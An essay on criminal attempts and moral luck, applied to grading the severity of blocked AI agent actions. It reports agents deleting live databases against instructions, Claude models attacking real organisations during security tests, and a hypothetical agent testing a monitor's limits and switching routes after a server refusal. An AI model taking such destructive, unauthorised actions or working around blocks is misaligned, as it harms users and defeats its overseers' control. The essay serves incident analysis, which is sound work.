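# Criminal attempts, moral luck and how to grade the severity of blocked AI agent actions

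## What do a failed crime and a blocked agent action have in common?

A criminal attempt is conduct that goes beyond preparing for a crime and aims to commit it, but does not complete it. For example, someone shoots at a person and misses, or leaves out poison that nobody takes. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since Plato over whether someone who tries and fails deserves the same treatment as someone who succeeds. People who run AI agents now face a version of that question. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions (running commands, editing files, sending messages) as well as answering. When something stops an agent from taking an action that would have done damage, somebody has to decide how serious the event was.

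The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the standard human example, in which two would-be murderers have the same intention and the same plan. One kills the intended victim. The other misses because the intended victim trips just as the shooter fires. Neither shooter controls the stumble, yet most people blame the killer more, and US law commonly punishes the killer more harshly. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why an accidental failure should earn a lighter sentence for a criminal who "may be equally dangerous and equally wicked". Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for the wider puzzle that blame and praise appear to depend on things the person did not control.

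The same can happen with two copies of one AI agent in place of the shooters. Each sends the same command to delete a company's records. Both agents did exactly the same thing, but one company loses its records while the other has only a log entry because a filter blocked the command.

### Agents, blocked actions and grades

Agents can work for a long time with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that should have had no internet connection. A later Anthropic assessment puts such runs at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The model alternated between written reasoning and tool calls (instructions to other software), with no human turn in between.

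A blocked action is a harmful action that an agent set out to take but that a safeguard, a person or the environment stopped before it caused harm. The safeguard is often a monitor, a second program that reads the agent's commands and can refuse them. The environment can also block an action by accident, for instance when a password has expired.

An incident scheme gives each event a severity grade to show how serious it is. Outcome-based grading uses the harm that occurred, while attempt-based grading uses what the agent tried to do. Both reflect an interest in the agent's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way across similar situations. Disposition matters because the same model may be running in thousands of other places, some without the filter that blocked the action.

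### What the law means by an attempt

Lawyers class attempts as inchoate (unfinished) crimes and distinguish them by how far the actor got. In a complete attempt, the actor does everything they believe necessary, but the intended result does not happen. In an incomplete attempt, the actor stops or is stopped before the last step. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *8.1 Attempt* gives an invented example of each. Matthew coats a steak in rat poison and throws it over the fence to kill a neighbour's dog, but the neighbours have taken the dog camping. His attempt is complete because he had nothing left to do. Judy's attempt is incomplete. She lets herself into the jewellery store where she works and disables the alarm, but the police switch on the lights while she is still entering the combination of the safe.

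Outside events stopped both the failed crime and the blocked agent action, and some definitions of attempt require this. The United States Institute of Peace published a model criminal code for countries emerging from conflict. *Section 10* of that code defines an attempt as a substantial step towards an offence that fails "because of circumstances independent of the intentions of the person". Under a separate clause on abandonment, a person who completely and voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose before the attempt succeeds is not liable for it.

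Conduct alone rarely makes a crime. The law also looks for a mental element, the state of mind an offence requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many US states have partly adopted, has four levels of it. Suppose an employee wipes a disk that holds her company's customer records:

- She acts with purpose if destroying the records is what she is after.
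- She acts with knowledge if she only wants the disk space back, but is aware that the records are practically certain to go.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk of harm. She suspects that the disk holds live records and wipes it without looking.
- Negligence requires no awareness. The risk never occurs to her, and her failure to see it falls grossly short of the care a reasonable person would take.

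Proof of a higher level of culpability satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no level, the Model Penal Code treats recklessness as enough. But most US jurisdictions require purpose for an attempt, so recklessness is generally not enough. Lumen Learning gives the example of a hiker who reads a sign warning of high fire danger, lights a cigarette and throws the burning match into dry brush, which doesn't catch fire. The hiker was reckless and could have faced a charge of reckless burning if the brush had burned, but he probably hasn't committed an attempt. Some states cover some of these cases with a separate offence of reckless endangerment.

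The gap matters for AI agents because the deletions by agents that made the news in 2026 look more like carelessness than intent. A grading scheme that copied the law of attempt exactly would not cover a careless command that happened to fail.

Saying that an AI agent "aims" to do something or "believes" something can safely mean only that its commands and written reasoning fit that description. Whether the agent has aims or beliefs in any further sense is a separate, disputed question.

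### One deletion, six endings

H2O's *Attempt*, a casebook introduction, asks whether the reason an attempt failed should matter, and whether it is better to reconsider than to try as hard as one can and be stopped by an obstacle. One example can illustrate most of the possible reasons for failure. A company tells an agent to cut its storage bill but leave live customer data alone. The agent finds that the customer database is the largest item on the bill and sets out to delete it.

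- (A) The command runs, and the database is gone.
- (B) A monitor blocks the command at the last moment.
- (C) The agent's credentials never allowed deletion, so the server refuses the command.
- (D) The database was a decoy filled with invented customers.
- (E) The agent withdraws the command itself before it takes effect.
- (F) The agent deletes the real database, which it believes is a test copy.

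In the first five cases, the agent identifies the database in its reasoning as live customer data, which is correct in all of them except D. In F, the data is live but the agent believes it isn't.

Case A corresponds to the completed crime, against which the law measures the others. In a similar real case, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a test version of the system. It used an access token that gave it far more access than the task needed. With a narrower token, the same command would have failed, and the result would have been close to case C.

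Whether the blocked command in B was a complete or an incomplete attempt depends on what the agent believed the last step was. If it sent the command expecting the data to be deleted, its attempt was complete, like Matthew's after he threw the steak. If it expected a confirmation prompt and the monitor blocked the command first, its attempt was closer to Judy's incomplete one at the safe. A reader could not tell which from a log that records only "deletion blocked".

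Both the missing permission in C and the decoy in D raise impossibility, the claim that an attempt should not count because, on the real facts or law, it could not have succeeded. The agent in C lacks the means to delete real data, while the agent in D can delete its target, but the data is fake. Police have long used decoys (Lumen Learning gives the example of a husband who pays an undercover officer to kill his wife), and safety testers build them for agents. A decoy adds a complication that a missing permission does not, because an agent that recognises the decoy and deletes it anyway may not have been aiming at customer data.

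In E, the agent withdraws, which raises the issue of abandonment and why the agent stopped. An agent that cancels after rereading its instructions seems to differ from one that cancels after finding a monitor in the process list. One of the models in Anthropic's report partly fits this case. It scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped its attack. Anthropic later used resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded session to see how often it acts the same way. In most of the re-runs, the model continued the attack.

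Case F differs from the others because the agent caused real harm without aiming to. The law would treat this as a mistake of fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An agent that sincerely believed it was deleting the test copy would not have deleted the live data purposely or knowingly. It could still have been reckless if its reasoning had registered the risk, or negligent if its reasoning had missed it. If the test copy had also been off limits, and deleting it was a lesser offence, the Code would hold a human in the agent's position liable at the grade of that lesser offence.

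Real cases have ended this way. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. However, an agent's belief can be hard to establish. Anthropic first explained its security incidents largely by the models' belief that their targets were simulated, but has since said that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements alone.

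In D, the agent mistakes a decoy for real data, and in F it mistakes real data for a test copy. Outcome-based grading ranks F as far more severe than D, while attempt-based grading reverses the order.

### Punishing a person and grading an event

Criminal law is cautious because punishment blames a person and can take years of their life. The *Model Penal Code* requires a voluntary act or a culpable failure to act for any conviction and, outside minor violations and some special statutes, a culpable state of mind for every material element of the offence. Severity grading, by contrast, helps an organisation decide which event to investigate first and what to fix. An overcautious grade may waste an engineer's day, which is a much smaller error than convicting an innocent person.

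Aviation rules separate prevention from blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Anthropic handled its own incidents similarly. It cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the test environments.

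In practice, the separation is incomplete on both sides. Lumen Learning gives prevention and deterrence as the rationale for punishing unfinished crimes. If police had to wait for the finished crime, they could not prevent the injury, and an offender who failed could keep trying. Incident records, in turn, can resemble charge sheets. For example, the AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS lists the companies alleged to have developed the system next to the parties it harmed.

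Even so, punishing crimes and grading agent incidents serve different purposes, so different reasons count. Hart's phrase joined danger to wickedness, but a scheme for grading agent incidents can leave out wickedness. It also has a reason to consider outcomes, whatever anyone deserves, because real losses need repair. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its public monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and classes the event as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential". The repair involved recovering the data and dealing with the car rental firms.

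The blocked command in B leaves nothing to recover, but the agent still tried to delete customer data against its instructions, and finding out why calls for the same investigation as in A. The mistaken deletion in F needs as much recovery work as A but a different investigation, into why the agent could not tell a live database from a test copy. A single severity grade has to put all three cases on one scale.

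## How much less do legal systems punish attempts than completed crimes?

Every legal system that punishes attempts has had to solve part of this problem, because it must grade failed crimes on the same scale as completed ones. The sentences for attempts vary widely. In England, attempted theft carries the same maximum sentence as theft. In Washington DC, stealing property worth $1,000 or more carries up to ten years in prison, while trying and failing to steal it carries up to 180 days.

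### From misdemeanour to graded offence

Early English law had no offence of attempt. Schulhofer's *Harm and Punishment* (1974), a critique of the weight that criminal law gives to results, says that actual damage was once a precondition of any crime. Lumen Learning lists Rex v Scofield (1784) among the first documented cases of attempt. Scofield had put a lighted candle among combustible material in a house he was renting, and the prosecution alleged that he meant to burn the house down. It did not burn, but Lord Mansfield held that conduct could be criminal even if the intended crime was never completed. Attempt did not become an offence that covered crimes in general until the 19th century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), an overview of US federal law.

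Judges at first treated every attempt as a misdemeanour, whether the person had tried to kill someone or steal a coat, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #13* (2017), a study of attempt penalties by the public body that was redrafting Washington's criminal law. Legislatures worked around this by creating offences such as "assault with intent to kill", which combined an ordinary assault with a further aim and carried far heavier sentences.

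Legal systems later began to tie the penalty for an attempt to the penalty for the completed crime. Among the older state statutes that the Model Penal Code's drafters reviewed, some halved the maximum, some moved the attempt down one class of offence, and some set a single ceiling for all attempts under the general statute. A few allowed the full penalty.

### Equal maximums, optional reductions and fixed discounts

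Lawyers usually cite section 5.05(1) of the Model Penal Code in support of punishing attempts and completed crimes equally. It gives most attempts the same grade as the most serious offence attempted. However, an attempt at a capital crime or a first-degree felony, including murder, counts only as a second-degree felony. This lowers the ordinary maximum sentence under the Code from life to ten years.

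In England, section 4 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 generally lets a court give any sentence for an attempt that it could have given for the full offence, including up to life for attempted murder. French law reaches a similar position because article 121-4 of the Penal Code treats a person who attempts a serious crime as a perpetrator of it, just like someone who completes it. The same applies to mid-level offences only where a specific provision covers attempts. Under article 121-5, an attempt exists once a person has begun to carry out the offence and only circumstances independent of their will interrupted it or made it fail.

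The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission cites the English scholar Glanville Williams's observation that courts punish attempts more lightly in practice, even where the legislature has set the same penalty as for the completed crime. A judge who can impose any sentence up to life can choose a shorter one because the victim survived.

German law makes the reduction optional. Under section 23(2) of the Criminal Code, a court may punish an attempt more leniently than the completed act, and section 49(1) fixes how much more leniently. Life imprisonment becomes a term of three to 15 years. A fixed maximum falls to three-quarters of its length, and minimum terms fall as well, for instance from five years to two. In deciding whether to mitigate, German courts weigh how close the attempt came to success, how dangerous it was and how much criminal energy the person put into it. A near miss can therefore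 get the full penalty. (Both German law and the Model Penal Code have further provisions for attempts that were never going to work, which belong with the topic of impossibility.)

Other legislatures fixed the discount in advance:

- Under section 463 of Canada's Criminal Code, an attempt at a crime that carries life has a maximum of 14 years, and an attempt at an indictable crime that carries 14 years or less has half the usual maximum. Attempted murder has its own section and can bring a life sentence.
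- Under article 56 of Italy's Penal Code, a court cuts the penalty by between one-third and two-thirds. If the completed crime carries life, the attempt carries at least 12 years.
- South Australia, whose statute AustLII publishes, allows life for attempted murder or treason and has a separate scale for other attempts.

If a crime carries a maximum sentence of ten years, the maximum for attempting it is also ten years in England, and in France if French law punishes attempts at that crime. The maximum is seven and a half years in Germany if the court mitigates the sentence, six years and eight months in Italy, and five years in Canada.

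Most US states also use a discount, despite the Model Penal Code. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission counted 36 US jurisdictions that punished most attempts less severely than the completed offence and 14 that punished them equally. (Its list of 14 includes Wyoming twice, so the second figure should be 13.) Only about five of the codes with equal punishment applied it without exceptions.

The most common reduction moves the attempt down one class, so its size depends on how far apart the classes are. In Oregon, as the Commission described it in 2017, an attempt at a 20-year felony carried ten years, half as much, while an attempt at a five-year felony became a one-year misdemeanour, a cut of four-fifths. In Colorado, an attempt at the lowest class of felony stayed in that class, so it got no reduction. An incident scheme for AI agents that places failed attempts one grade lower will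 have similar irregularities unless its grades are evenly spaced.

### The 50 per cent rule that Congress blocked

The law in Washington, D.C. shows how penalties for attempts can become inconsistent when a legislature sets them one at a time. The default maximum is 180 days for most attempts and five years for an attempted crime of violence. But the statute on destroying property also covers anyone who "attempts to" destroy it, so when the property is worth $1,000 or more, the maximum is ten years whether or not the attempt succeeds. Attempted theft of the same property falls under the 180-day default.

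In a few cases, an attempt carries a longer sentence than the completed crime. A completed assault that causes significant bodily injury carries three years, while an attempt at it appears to carry five, because the default for violent crimes applies. The Commission pointed to a 1964 decision that seems to stop courts from giving the higher sentence. It found no discernible reason for the differences between these penalties.

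Its 2017 draft replaced them with a single default of half the maximum sentence for the completed offence, and allowed for a list of exceptions. The bill that the D.C. Council (2021) took up kept the one-half limit and applied it after any penalty enhancements. The Council enacted its revised code on 17 January 2023. Congress, which can overturn the District's laws, disapproved it on 20 March 2023 in *Public Law 118-1* (2023). According to WTOP's *What’s next for DC’s criminal code after it was rejected by Congress?* (2023), lawmakers in both parties had voiced concern about rising violent crime, and the District went back to a century-old code. The 180-day and five-year limits remain in the D.C. Code's section *Attempts to commit crime* (2026).

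The vote kept the penalty for attempted murder low. FWD.us, an advocacy group that supported the revision, pointed out that the new code would have quadrupled the existing five-year maximum, even with its 50 per cent discount for attempts.

### Murder and attempted murder in three systems

In the standard example of moral luck, one of two shooters kills, while the other misses because the intended victim trips. We assume that the killing meets each system's definition of murder (first-degree murder in Washington).

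| System | The shooter who kills | The shooter who misses |
|---|---|---|
| England | Life, which the judge must impose | Any term up to life |
| Germany | Life, which the judge must impose | Life, or 3 to 15 years if the court mitigates |
| Washington DC | 30 years to life | Up to 5 years for attempted murder, or 2 to 15 years for assault with intent to kill |

In England, a shooter who murders someone and one who tries to but misses face the same maximum sentence, but it is mandatory only for the murderer. A German court has to decide whether to reduce the sentence because the shooter missed, and a bullet that passed close to the victim's head is a reason to refuse. In Washington, the minimum sentence for the murderer is six times the maximum for attempted murder.

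The charge of assault with intent to kill narrows that gap for a shooter but does little for other methods. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quotes a Maryland court's example of a poisoner, who has attempted murder but may have committed no assault, especially if the poison never touched the victim. In Washington, a person who leaves out poison that nobody drinks may face a third of the maximum sentence for someone who shoots and misses, even though both have made a complete attempt to kill. The difference comes from an old fix to the common law and would be hard to defend as a judgement about danger or blame.

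US federal sentencing also has a large gap. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a conspiracy to murder starts at offence level 33, but if the victim dies, the court applies the guideline for first-degree murder. That guideline starts at level 43, the top of the scale, where the recommended sentence is life in prison.

### The federal three-level rule and the blocked deletion

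The Congressional Research Service reports that most federal attempts carry the same statutory maximum as the completed crime. To choose a sentence within that maximum, judges consult the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. The judge works out an offence level, and a table converts that level and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months in prison.

Section 2X1.1 of the Guidelines covers attempts that have no guideline of their own. In the text that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) published in November 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

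1. The judge starts from the offence level for the completed crime, and adds adjustments for any further conduct that the defendant intended, if the evidence establishes it with reasonable certainty.
2. The judge takes off three levels because the crime was only an attempt.
3. The judge does not take off the three levels if the defendant had completed all the acts they believed necessary. The same applies if the defendant was about to complete them and only arrest, or a similar event beyond their control, intervened.

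The U.S. Sentencing Commission saw no reason for leniency in most attempts that reach court, because they were substantially complete or the police or the victim interrupted them just before completion. The reduction is for people the police arrest well before they have done what the crime required. It is unavailable for certain offences, including some that involve terrorism. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a submission to Congress, specifies 1 November 2026 as the effective date for further changes. The first removes enhancements and other adjustments from about 20 guidelines but does not change section 2X1.1.

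In the Commission's example of a partly finished crime, a group plans to steal $800,000 but completes, or is about to complete, only the steps needed to steal $30,000. The judge subtracts three from the level for an $800,000 theft, compares the result with the level for a $30,000 theft, and uses the higher. Under the November 2025 loss table, an ordinary theft of $800,000 is level 20 and one of $30,000 is level 10, so the attempt gets level 17. For a defendant with little or no criminal record, this lowers the sentencing range from 33–41 months to 24–30 months, a cut of a little over a quarter.

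Although an agent can't be imprisoned, the same calculation can rank the severity of case B, in which a monitor blocks an agent's command to delete the customer database. If the agent expected the command to delete the data, it had done everything it believed necessary, so there is no reduction. If it expected a confirmation prompt first, it was one step short when the monitor stopped it. There is still no reduction, because the monitor was beyond the agent's control. Either way, case B is as severe as case A, in which the database is gone.

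A reviewer who followed section 2X1.1 would therefore rarely need to know whether B was a complete or an incomplete attempt. The three levels would come off only if the monitor had acted much earlier, say while the agent was still looking for credentials with the power to delete. (Whether that is an attempt at all depends on where preparation ends.)

Suppose, as a counterpart to the $800,000 theft, that the agent set out to wipe ten databases and the monitor stopped it after nine. The nine completed deletions might well earn a higher grade than ten attempted ones would after the discount, and the reviewer would use the higher grade.

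The rule also limits speculation. If police arrest two people while they are still planning an armed bank robbery, the judge would not ordinarily add levels for taking hostages or firing shots unless the pair specifically intended to do so. In case B, a reviewer following this approach would count the customer database, which the agent had identified as its target, but not later losses that nobody can find in its plan.

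Deciding what someone believed necessary can take even a court a lot of work. One murder-for-hire conspiracy came before the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit more than once, and by the 2023 decision the only substantial issue left was whether the trial judge had been wrong to refuse the three-level reduction (Rogers, 2023). An agent's written reasoning may make this easier to decide, if it accurately reflects what the agent was doing.

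### The reasons legislators gave

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission sorts the arguments about punishing attempts into two traditions. Objectivists hold that the core of a crime is causing or risking harm, so a crime that does the intended harm deserves more punishment than a failed attempt. Subjectivists hold that the core is the person's decision to do harm, which is the same whether or not the plan works. Outcome-based grading of agent incidents resembles the objectivist position, and attempt-based grading resembles the subjectivist one.

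The drafters of the Model Penal Code were mostly subjectivists. Herbert Wechsler, the Code's chief drafter, and two colleagues explained the drafters' reasoning in a 1961 article that the Commission quotes. Where a sentence aims to deal with and correct an offender's "anti-social disposition", they expected it to make little difference whether the attempt succeeded. A person who shoots and misses needs restraining about as much as one who shoots and hits. Of the criminal law's reasoning, this part is closest to the purpose of grading agent incidents, because it concerns what the person is likely to do next and doesn't require a theory of what they deserve.

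The drafters based their exception for the gravest crimes on deterrence. Someone who attempts murder intends to succeed and is, by assumption, already ignoring the penalty for murder, so the threat of an equal penalty for failing can add little. Because the heaviest sentences are so harsh on the offender, the drafters thought the law should use them sparingly and could drop them for attempts. They judged that the penalties for a second-degree felony were enough to address the danger the person posed.

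The argument is reasonable but too broad. A thief also intends to succeed, so the argument would support a discount for attempted theft, which the Code does not give. The legal scholar Paul Robinson, whom the Commission also quotes, offers a more political explanation. He says the drafters let results affect grading in cases such as homicide, where their view that results should not matter was unpopular and most likely to cause a public outcry.

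The public seems to favour punishing attempts less than completed crimes. Robinson and the psychologist John Darley asked people to assign punishments to hypothetical offenders. When the offender had done everything necessary and failed only because of circumstances outside his control, respondents lowered his liability by about 1.7 grades on the study's scale. The reduction appears to have been larger when somebody stopped him earlier. Respondents considered the offender's state of mind when deciding whether he should be liable at all, then gave weight to the harm when deciding how much to punish him. The Washington draft relied partly on these findings. They are good evidence of what punishment people think offenders deserve, but they are less relevant to which blocked command an engineer should investigate first.

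Another reason to punish attempts less is that it gives people an incentive to stop. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that time may pass between beginning a crime and finishing it, and that keeping the heavier penalty for the finished crime may lead some people to change their minds. If the penalties are equal, a burglar who has already forced the door doesn't reduce his punishment by going home.

Beccaria's argument works for incomplete attempts but is much weaker once a shooter has fired, although a lower penalty might still discourage a second shot. Section 2X1.1 roughly follows this division, since it allows the reduction only to people who still had steps left to take. Many systems also give a complete defence to a person who voluntarily abandons the attempt, which is a stronger incentive than a few months off a sentence. An AI agent would respond to a lower severity grade only if the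 grade affected its training or instructions, so the argument does not automatically apply to AI agents.

### Schulhofer, Ashworth and the replies

Schulhofer opens his critique with a man who tries to kill his wife. She may escape unharmed, suffer an ordinary injury, suffer one of the especially serious injuries that the law calls mayhem, or die. The man's crime becomes graver with each outcome, though his actions and state of mind may be identical in all four cases. The outcome may depend on exactly where he wounds her or how quickly a neighbour intervenes. Schulhofer argues that, at first sight, none of the usual purposes of punishment justifies treating these cases differently. The man is equally dangerous and equally in need of reform in each case, and if punishment should follow moral blame, his blame looks equal too.

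Retaliation, which matches punishment to the damage done, would explain the difference. Schulhofer quotes Glanville Williams, who thought that only "a crude retaliation theory" could account for lighter punishment of attempts. Yet legislatures continued to grade crimes by their results even though judges, scholars and the drafters of modern codes had widely rejected retaliation as a purpose of criminal law, and a few state constitutions prohibited it.

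Schulhofer's most practical complaint is about how the law punishes carelessness. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly endangering someone's life is only a misdemeanour if the person survives, even with a serious injury. Negligently causing a death is a felony, although negligence is a lower level of fault than recklessness. A reckless driver who hits nobody may face little or no penalty, while drivers who killed someone have received five years or more in prison, and in a few cases life sentences for murder.

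Courts did not always accept such severity. Some reversed convictions on grounds close to the victim's own carelessness, which is officially no defence, and Schulhofer thinks this added to the confusion in the law. A scheme for AI agents that graded careless commands by their results would have the same imbalance. A reckless deletion that failed because of an expired password would get a very low severity grade, while the next one, from the same model with the same fault, would get the highest grade if it succeeded.

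Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer, took a subjectivist view in a 1988 article comparing the Model Penal Code with the common law, and criticised the role of resulting harm. Subjectivists hold that people should answer for what they were trying to do and believed they were doing, because outcomes are partly beyond their control, so they think a complete attempt deserves the same punishment as the finished crime. Leniency is easier to justify for an incomplete attempt, since the person had not yet gone through with it and might have stopped. Ashworth's objection is therefore strongest against discounts such as Canada's, which apply however close the person came, and weakest against section 2X1.1.

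One defense of the discount is that the law should defer to people's "obstinate sense of a difference" between causing harm and failing to. H.L.A. Hart wrote this with Tony Honoré before he questioned the lighter sentence for accidental failure. Schulhofer cites the passage as a near-apology for the lack of a convincing rationale, and it seems to be little more than that. Deference also has a practical justification. Jurors who think a failed attempt deserves less than murder may acquit the defendant if a conviction would bring the penalty for murder. If that happened often, equal penalties would let more dangerous people go free. This concern doesn't apply where there is no jury, as in an internal review of an agent's logs.

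Another reply is that the state should punish no more than it needs to. If sentencing people who fail as heavily as people who succeed achieves nothing, the state should spare those who fail the extra years. This is a reason to punish less, but it does not explain why the shorter sentence should go to a shooter who missed because the victim happened to trip. A legislature could save as much prison time by lowering the penalty both for that shooter and for one who hit the victim.

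Failure can also be evidence about the person. Someone who fires wide may not have wanted badly enough to kill, and a burglar who gives up at the second lock may be less determined or less skilled than one who gets through. Punishing such failures less would also make sense to a subjectivist, because the reduction would depend on how dangerous the person is. But this reasoning doesn't cover every failure, since the stumble that saved the victim was not evidence about the shooter, and the monitor's block in case B is not evidence that the agent was less determined to delete the database than the agent in case A.

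## When does preparation become an attempt, and what if the actor stops?

A court can grade an attempt only after deciding that one has begun. Buying a knife is not yet attempted murder, but stabbing at a victim and missing is. Legal systems draw the line at different points between the two, so conduct that is a serious crime in one system can fall short of an attempt in another.

### Five tests for where an attempt begins

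Under the strictest test, an attempt begins only when the person takes the last step that depends on them. In an English case from 1855, a baker with a contract to feed a parish's poor delivered underweight loaves and handed in the tickets that entitled him to payment. The parish had not yet paid him, but he had nothing left to do, and the judges upheld his conviction for attempting to get the money by false pretences. If courts always required a last act, only complete attempts would count, and police who wanted a conviction for attempted murder would have to wait until the gunman fired.

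The dangerous proximity test draws the line slightly earlier. In its best-known case, *People v. Rizzo*, four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man who was due to carry a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites without finding him before the police, who had been following, arrested them. Crane (1927) wrote for New York's highest court that an attempt must come so close to success that the crime would very probably have followed "but for timely interference". He compared the men, who had not yet found anyone to rob, to burglars caught while still looking for the right building, and the court overturned Charles Rizzo's conviction.

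Lumen Learning describes a third test, unequivocality, under which the person's acts must show by themselves that they had no purpose other than the crime. A husband who hands cash to a supposed hit man meets this test, and the prosecutor doesn't need to bring up a motive such as the wife's life insurance. Many dangerous acts fail the test because they also have innocent explanations.

The *Model Penal Code* shifted the focus from what the person still has to do to what they have already done. It requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The Code lists acts that a court may not dismiss as insufficient if they corroborate that purpose, including lying in wait, scouting the scene, and collecting materials for the crime near the planned location. Pennsylvania is one of the states that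 use the substantial-step wording, according to Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes* (2026).

The list also includes "searching for or following the contemplated victim," which Rizzo and his companions had done with guns in the car. Under the Code, a jury could have convicted them of attempted robbery on the same facts that New York's highest court found insufficient. Crane opened his opinion by praising the police for preventing a serious crime, then explained why they had acted too soon to prove an attempt. The Code's drafters largely removed that conflict between stopping a crime early and being able to prosecute it.

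England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Northern Ireland has the same wording, which a court there set out as current law in an attempted murder ruling (Judiciary NI, 2025). The phrase leaves judges a lot of discretion. In *Regina v Campbell* (Watkins, 1991), police had stopped a man within a yard of a post office. He was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and he admitted that he had planned to rob the post office. The Court of Appeal still overturned his conviction, because he had not gone in, reached the counter or threatened anyone.

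The same court went further in R v Geddes (1996). Geddes had entered a school with a large knife, rope and masking tape and waited in a lavatory. The prosecution said he meant to seize a boy. The court decided he had only got himself ready, because he had not approached any pupil. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called this approach "far too narrow" in its 2009 report *Conspiracy and Attempts*. It gave the example of a man who creeps up behind his victim to strangle him. A police officer grabs the man's hands just as he takes them out of his pockets. By the reasoning in Geddes, he has not attempted murder.

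The Commission had proposed splitting the offence into "attempt" for last acts and "criminal preparation" for the steps just before them, but later dropped the idea. Judges have since denied that Geddes requires a last act. Morgan (2011), in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone*, upheld the attempted murder convictions of Stone, who entered Northern Ireland's Parliament Buildings to kill two politicians. He lit the fuse of a bomb meant as a diversion, and security guards then overpowered him in the entrance, well short of the debating chamber. Morgan asked whether Stone had moved from planning to carrying out the plan, and found that lighting the fuse was enough. The court did not say whether any earlier act would have been enough.

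### Does a clear plan move the line?

Rizzo's and Campbell's intentions were never in much doubt, yet both won their appeals. Other courts let strong evidence of a plan affect whether they classify conduct as preparation or an attempt. Briggs (2018), in *Criminal Attempts*, traces New Zealand's move to this approach. In 1982, its Court of Appeal considered a gang with balaclavas and loaded air rifles whom police had stopped a mile from the post office they planned to rob. The court treated intention and conduct as separate questions and found only preparation. In 2010, the same court rejected that result and upheld a charge against a man who had set out his intentions in text messages and was waiting at the agreed meeting place when police arrived.

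The later approach has a limit. In a judgment that Oxford University Press (2018) quotes in a textbook update, New Zealand's Supreme Court said that a clear intention helps a court recognise what an ambiguous act was for, but does not turn mere preparation into an attempt. Briggs worries that a skilled prosecutor could make almost any conduct look guilty if the plan beside it is damning enough. The same risk arises with AI agents because they often write out their plans. A reviewer who has just read a plan to delete a database may find every later file listing suspicious.

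### Stopping in time

English law gives no defence to a person who abandons a crime after their actions already count as an attempt. Krebs (2024), in *Withdrawal from attempts?*, gives the example of a man who swings a baseball bat at his ex-wife's partner, meaning to kill him, and misses. He lifts the bat again, sees the fear in the other man's eyes, drops the bat and walks away. In England he has very probably committed attempted murder. An accomplice who withdraws in time may escape liability even if the killing goes ahead, and Krebs argues that the law should treat the two similarly. In 1980 the Law Commission took the view that withdrawal should lead to a lighter sentence.

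The Model Penal Code makes abandonment a complete defence if it is both voluntary and complete. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 18* (2018), which proposed a similar rule for Washington, illustrates the limits with a would-be robber who reaches a bank and then leaves:

- If she leaves because the robbery looks too risky, or because she lacks something she needs for it, her abandonment is not voluntary.
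- If she leaves because another day or another bank would be better, it is not complete.

Under that draft, the defence fails if such a reason played any part in her decision, and she has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. Her decision can still be voluntary if other people influenced it, for example if her parents persuaded her that the crime would be wrong.

The purpose of the defence explains why it doesn't cover people who stop because of a guard or a locked door. Krebs describes two main justifications: the defence gives people a reason to stop, and people who stop have shown themselves to be less dangerous. A robber who turns back at the sight of a guard already had a reason to stop, and may well return when the guard has gone. In a case that Briggs describes, three men drove towards a bank they planned to rob, saw a police car and drove off. A majority of Canada's Supreme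 Court held that they had attempted the robbery.

German law also excuses voluntary withdrawal, but what the person must do depends on how far they have gone. An attempt begins when someone takes steps that will lead immediately to the crime as they picture it, a point that German courts identify with the phrase "Here we go!" A person only has to stop if the attempt is incomplete, but must prevent the result if it is complete. For example, someone who has posted poisoned chocolates has to warn the recipient or get the box back. If the chocolates would never have arrived anyway, a serious effort to prevent the result is enough. Withdrawal is impossible once the person thinks the attempt has failed.

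German lawyers use a rule of thumb that stopping was voluntary if the person could have continued but did not want to, and involuntary if they wanted to continue but could not. The rule works well when a locked door stops a robber, but less well when the obstacle is a guard, since a determined robber could still go ahead at greater risk. German courts therefore also consider whether outside pressure determined the decision. The person's motive need not be admirable. The Washington draft was stricter because it required a genuine repudiation of the crime.

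### An agent session, step by step

Suppose that the agent with the storage bill to cut begins by writing a plan to delete the live customer database, which is off limits. It searches for credentials that would let it do so, then tests the boundary by deleting an empty table on the same server to see whether anything stops it. It issues the command to delete the database, and the server refuses. The agent then tries to delete the whole disk through the storage provider's controls. By analogy with the human cases, the tests would probably treat these steps as follows:

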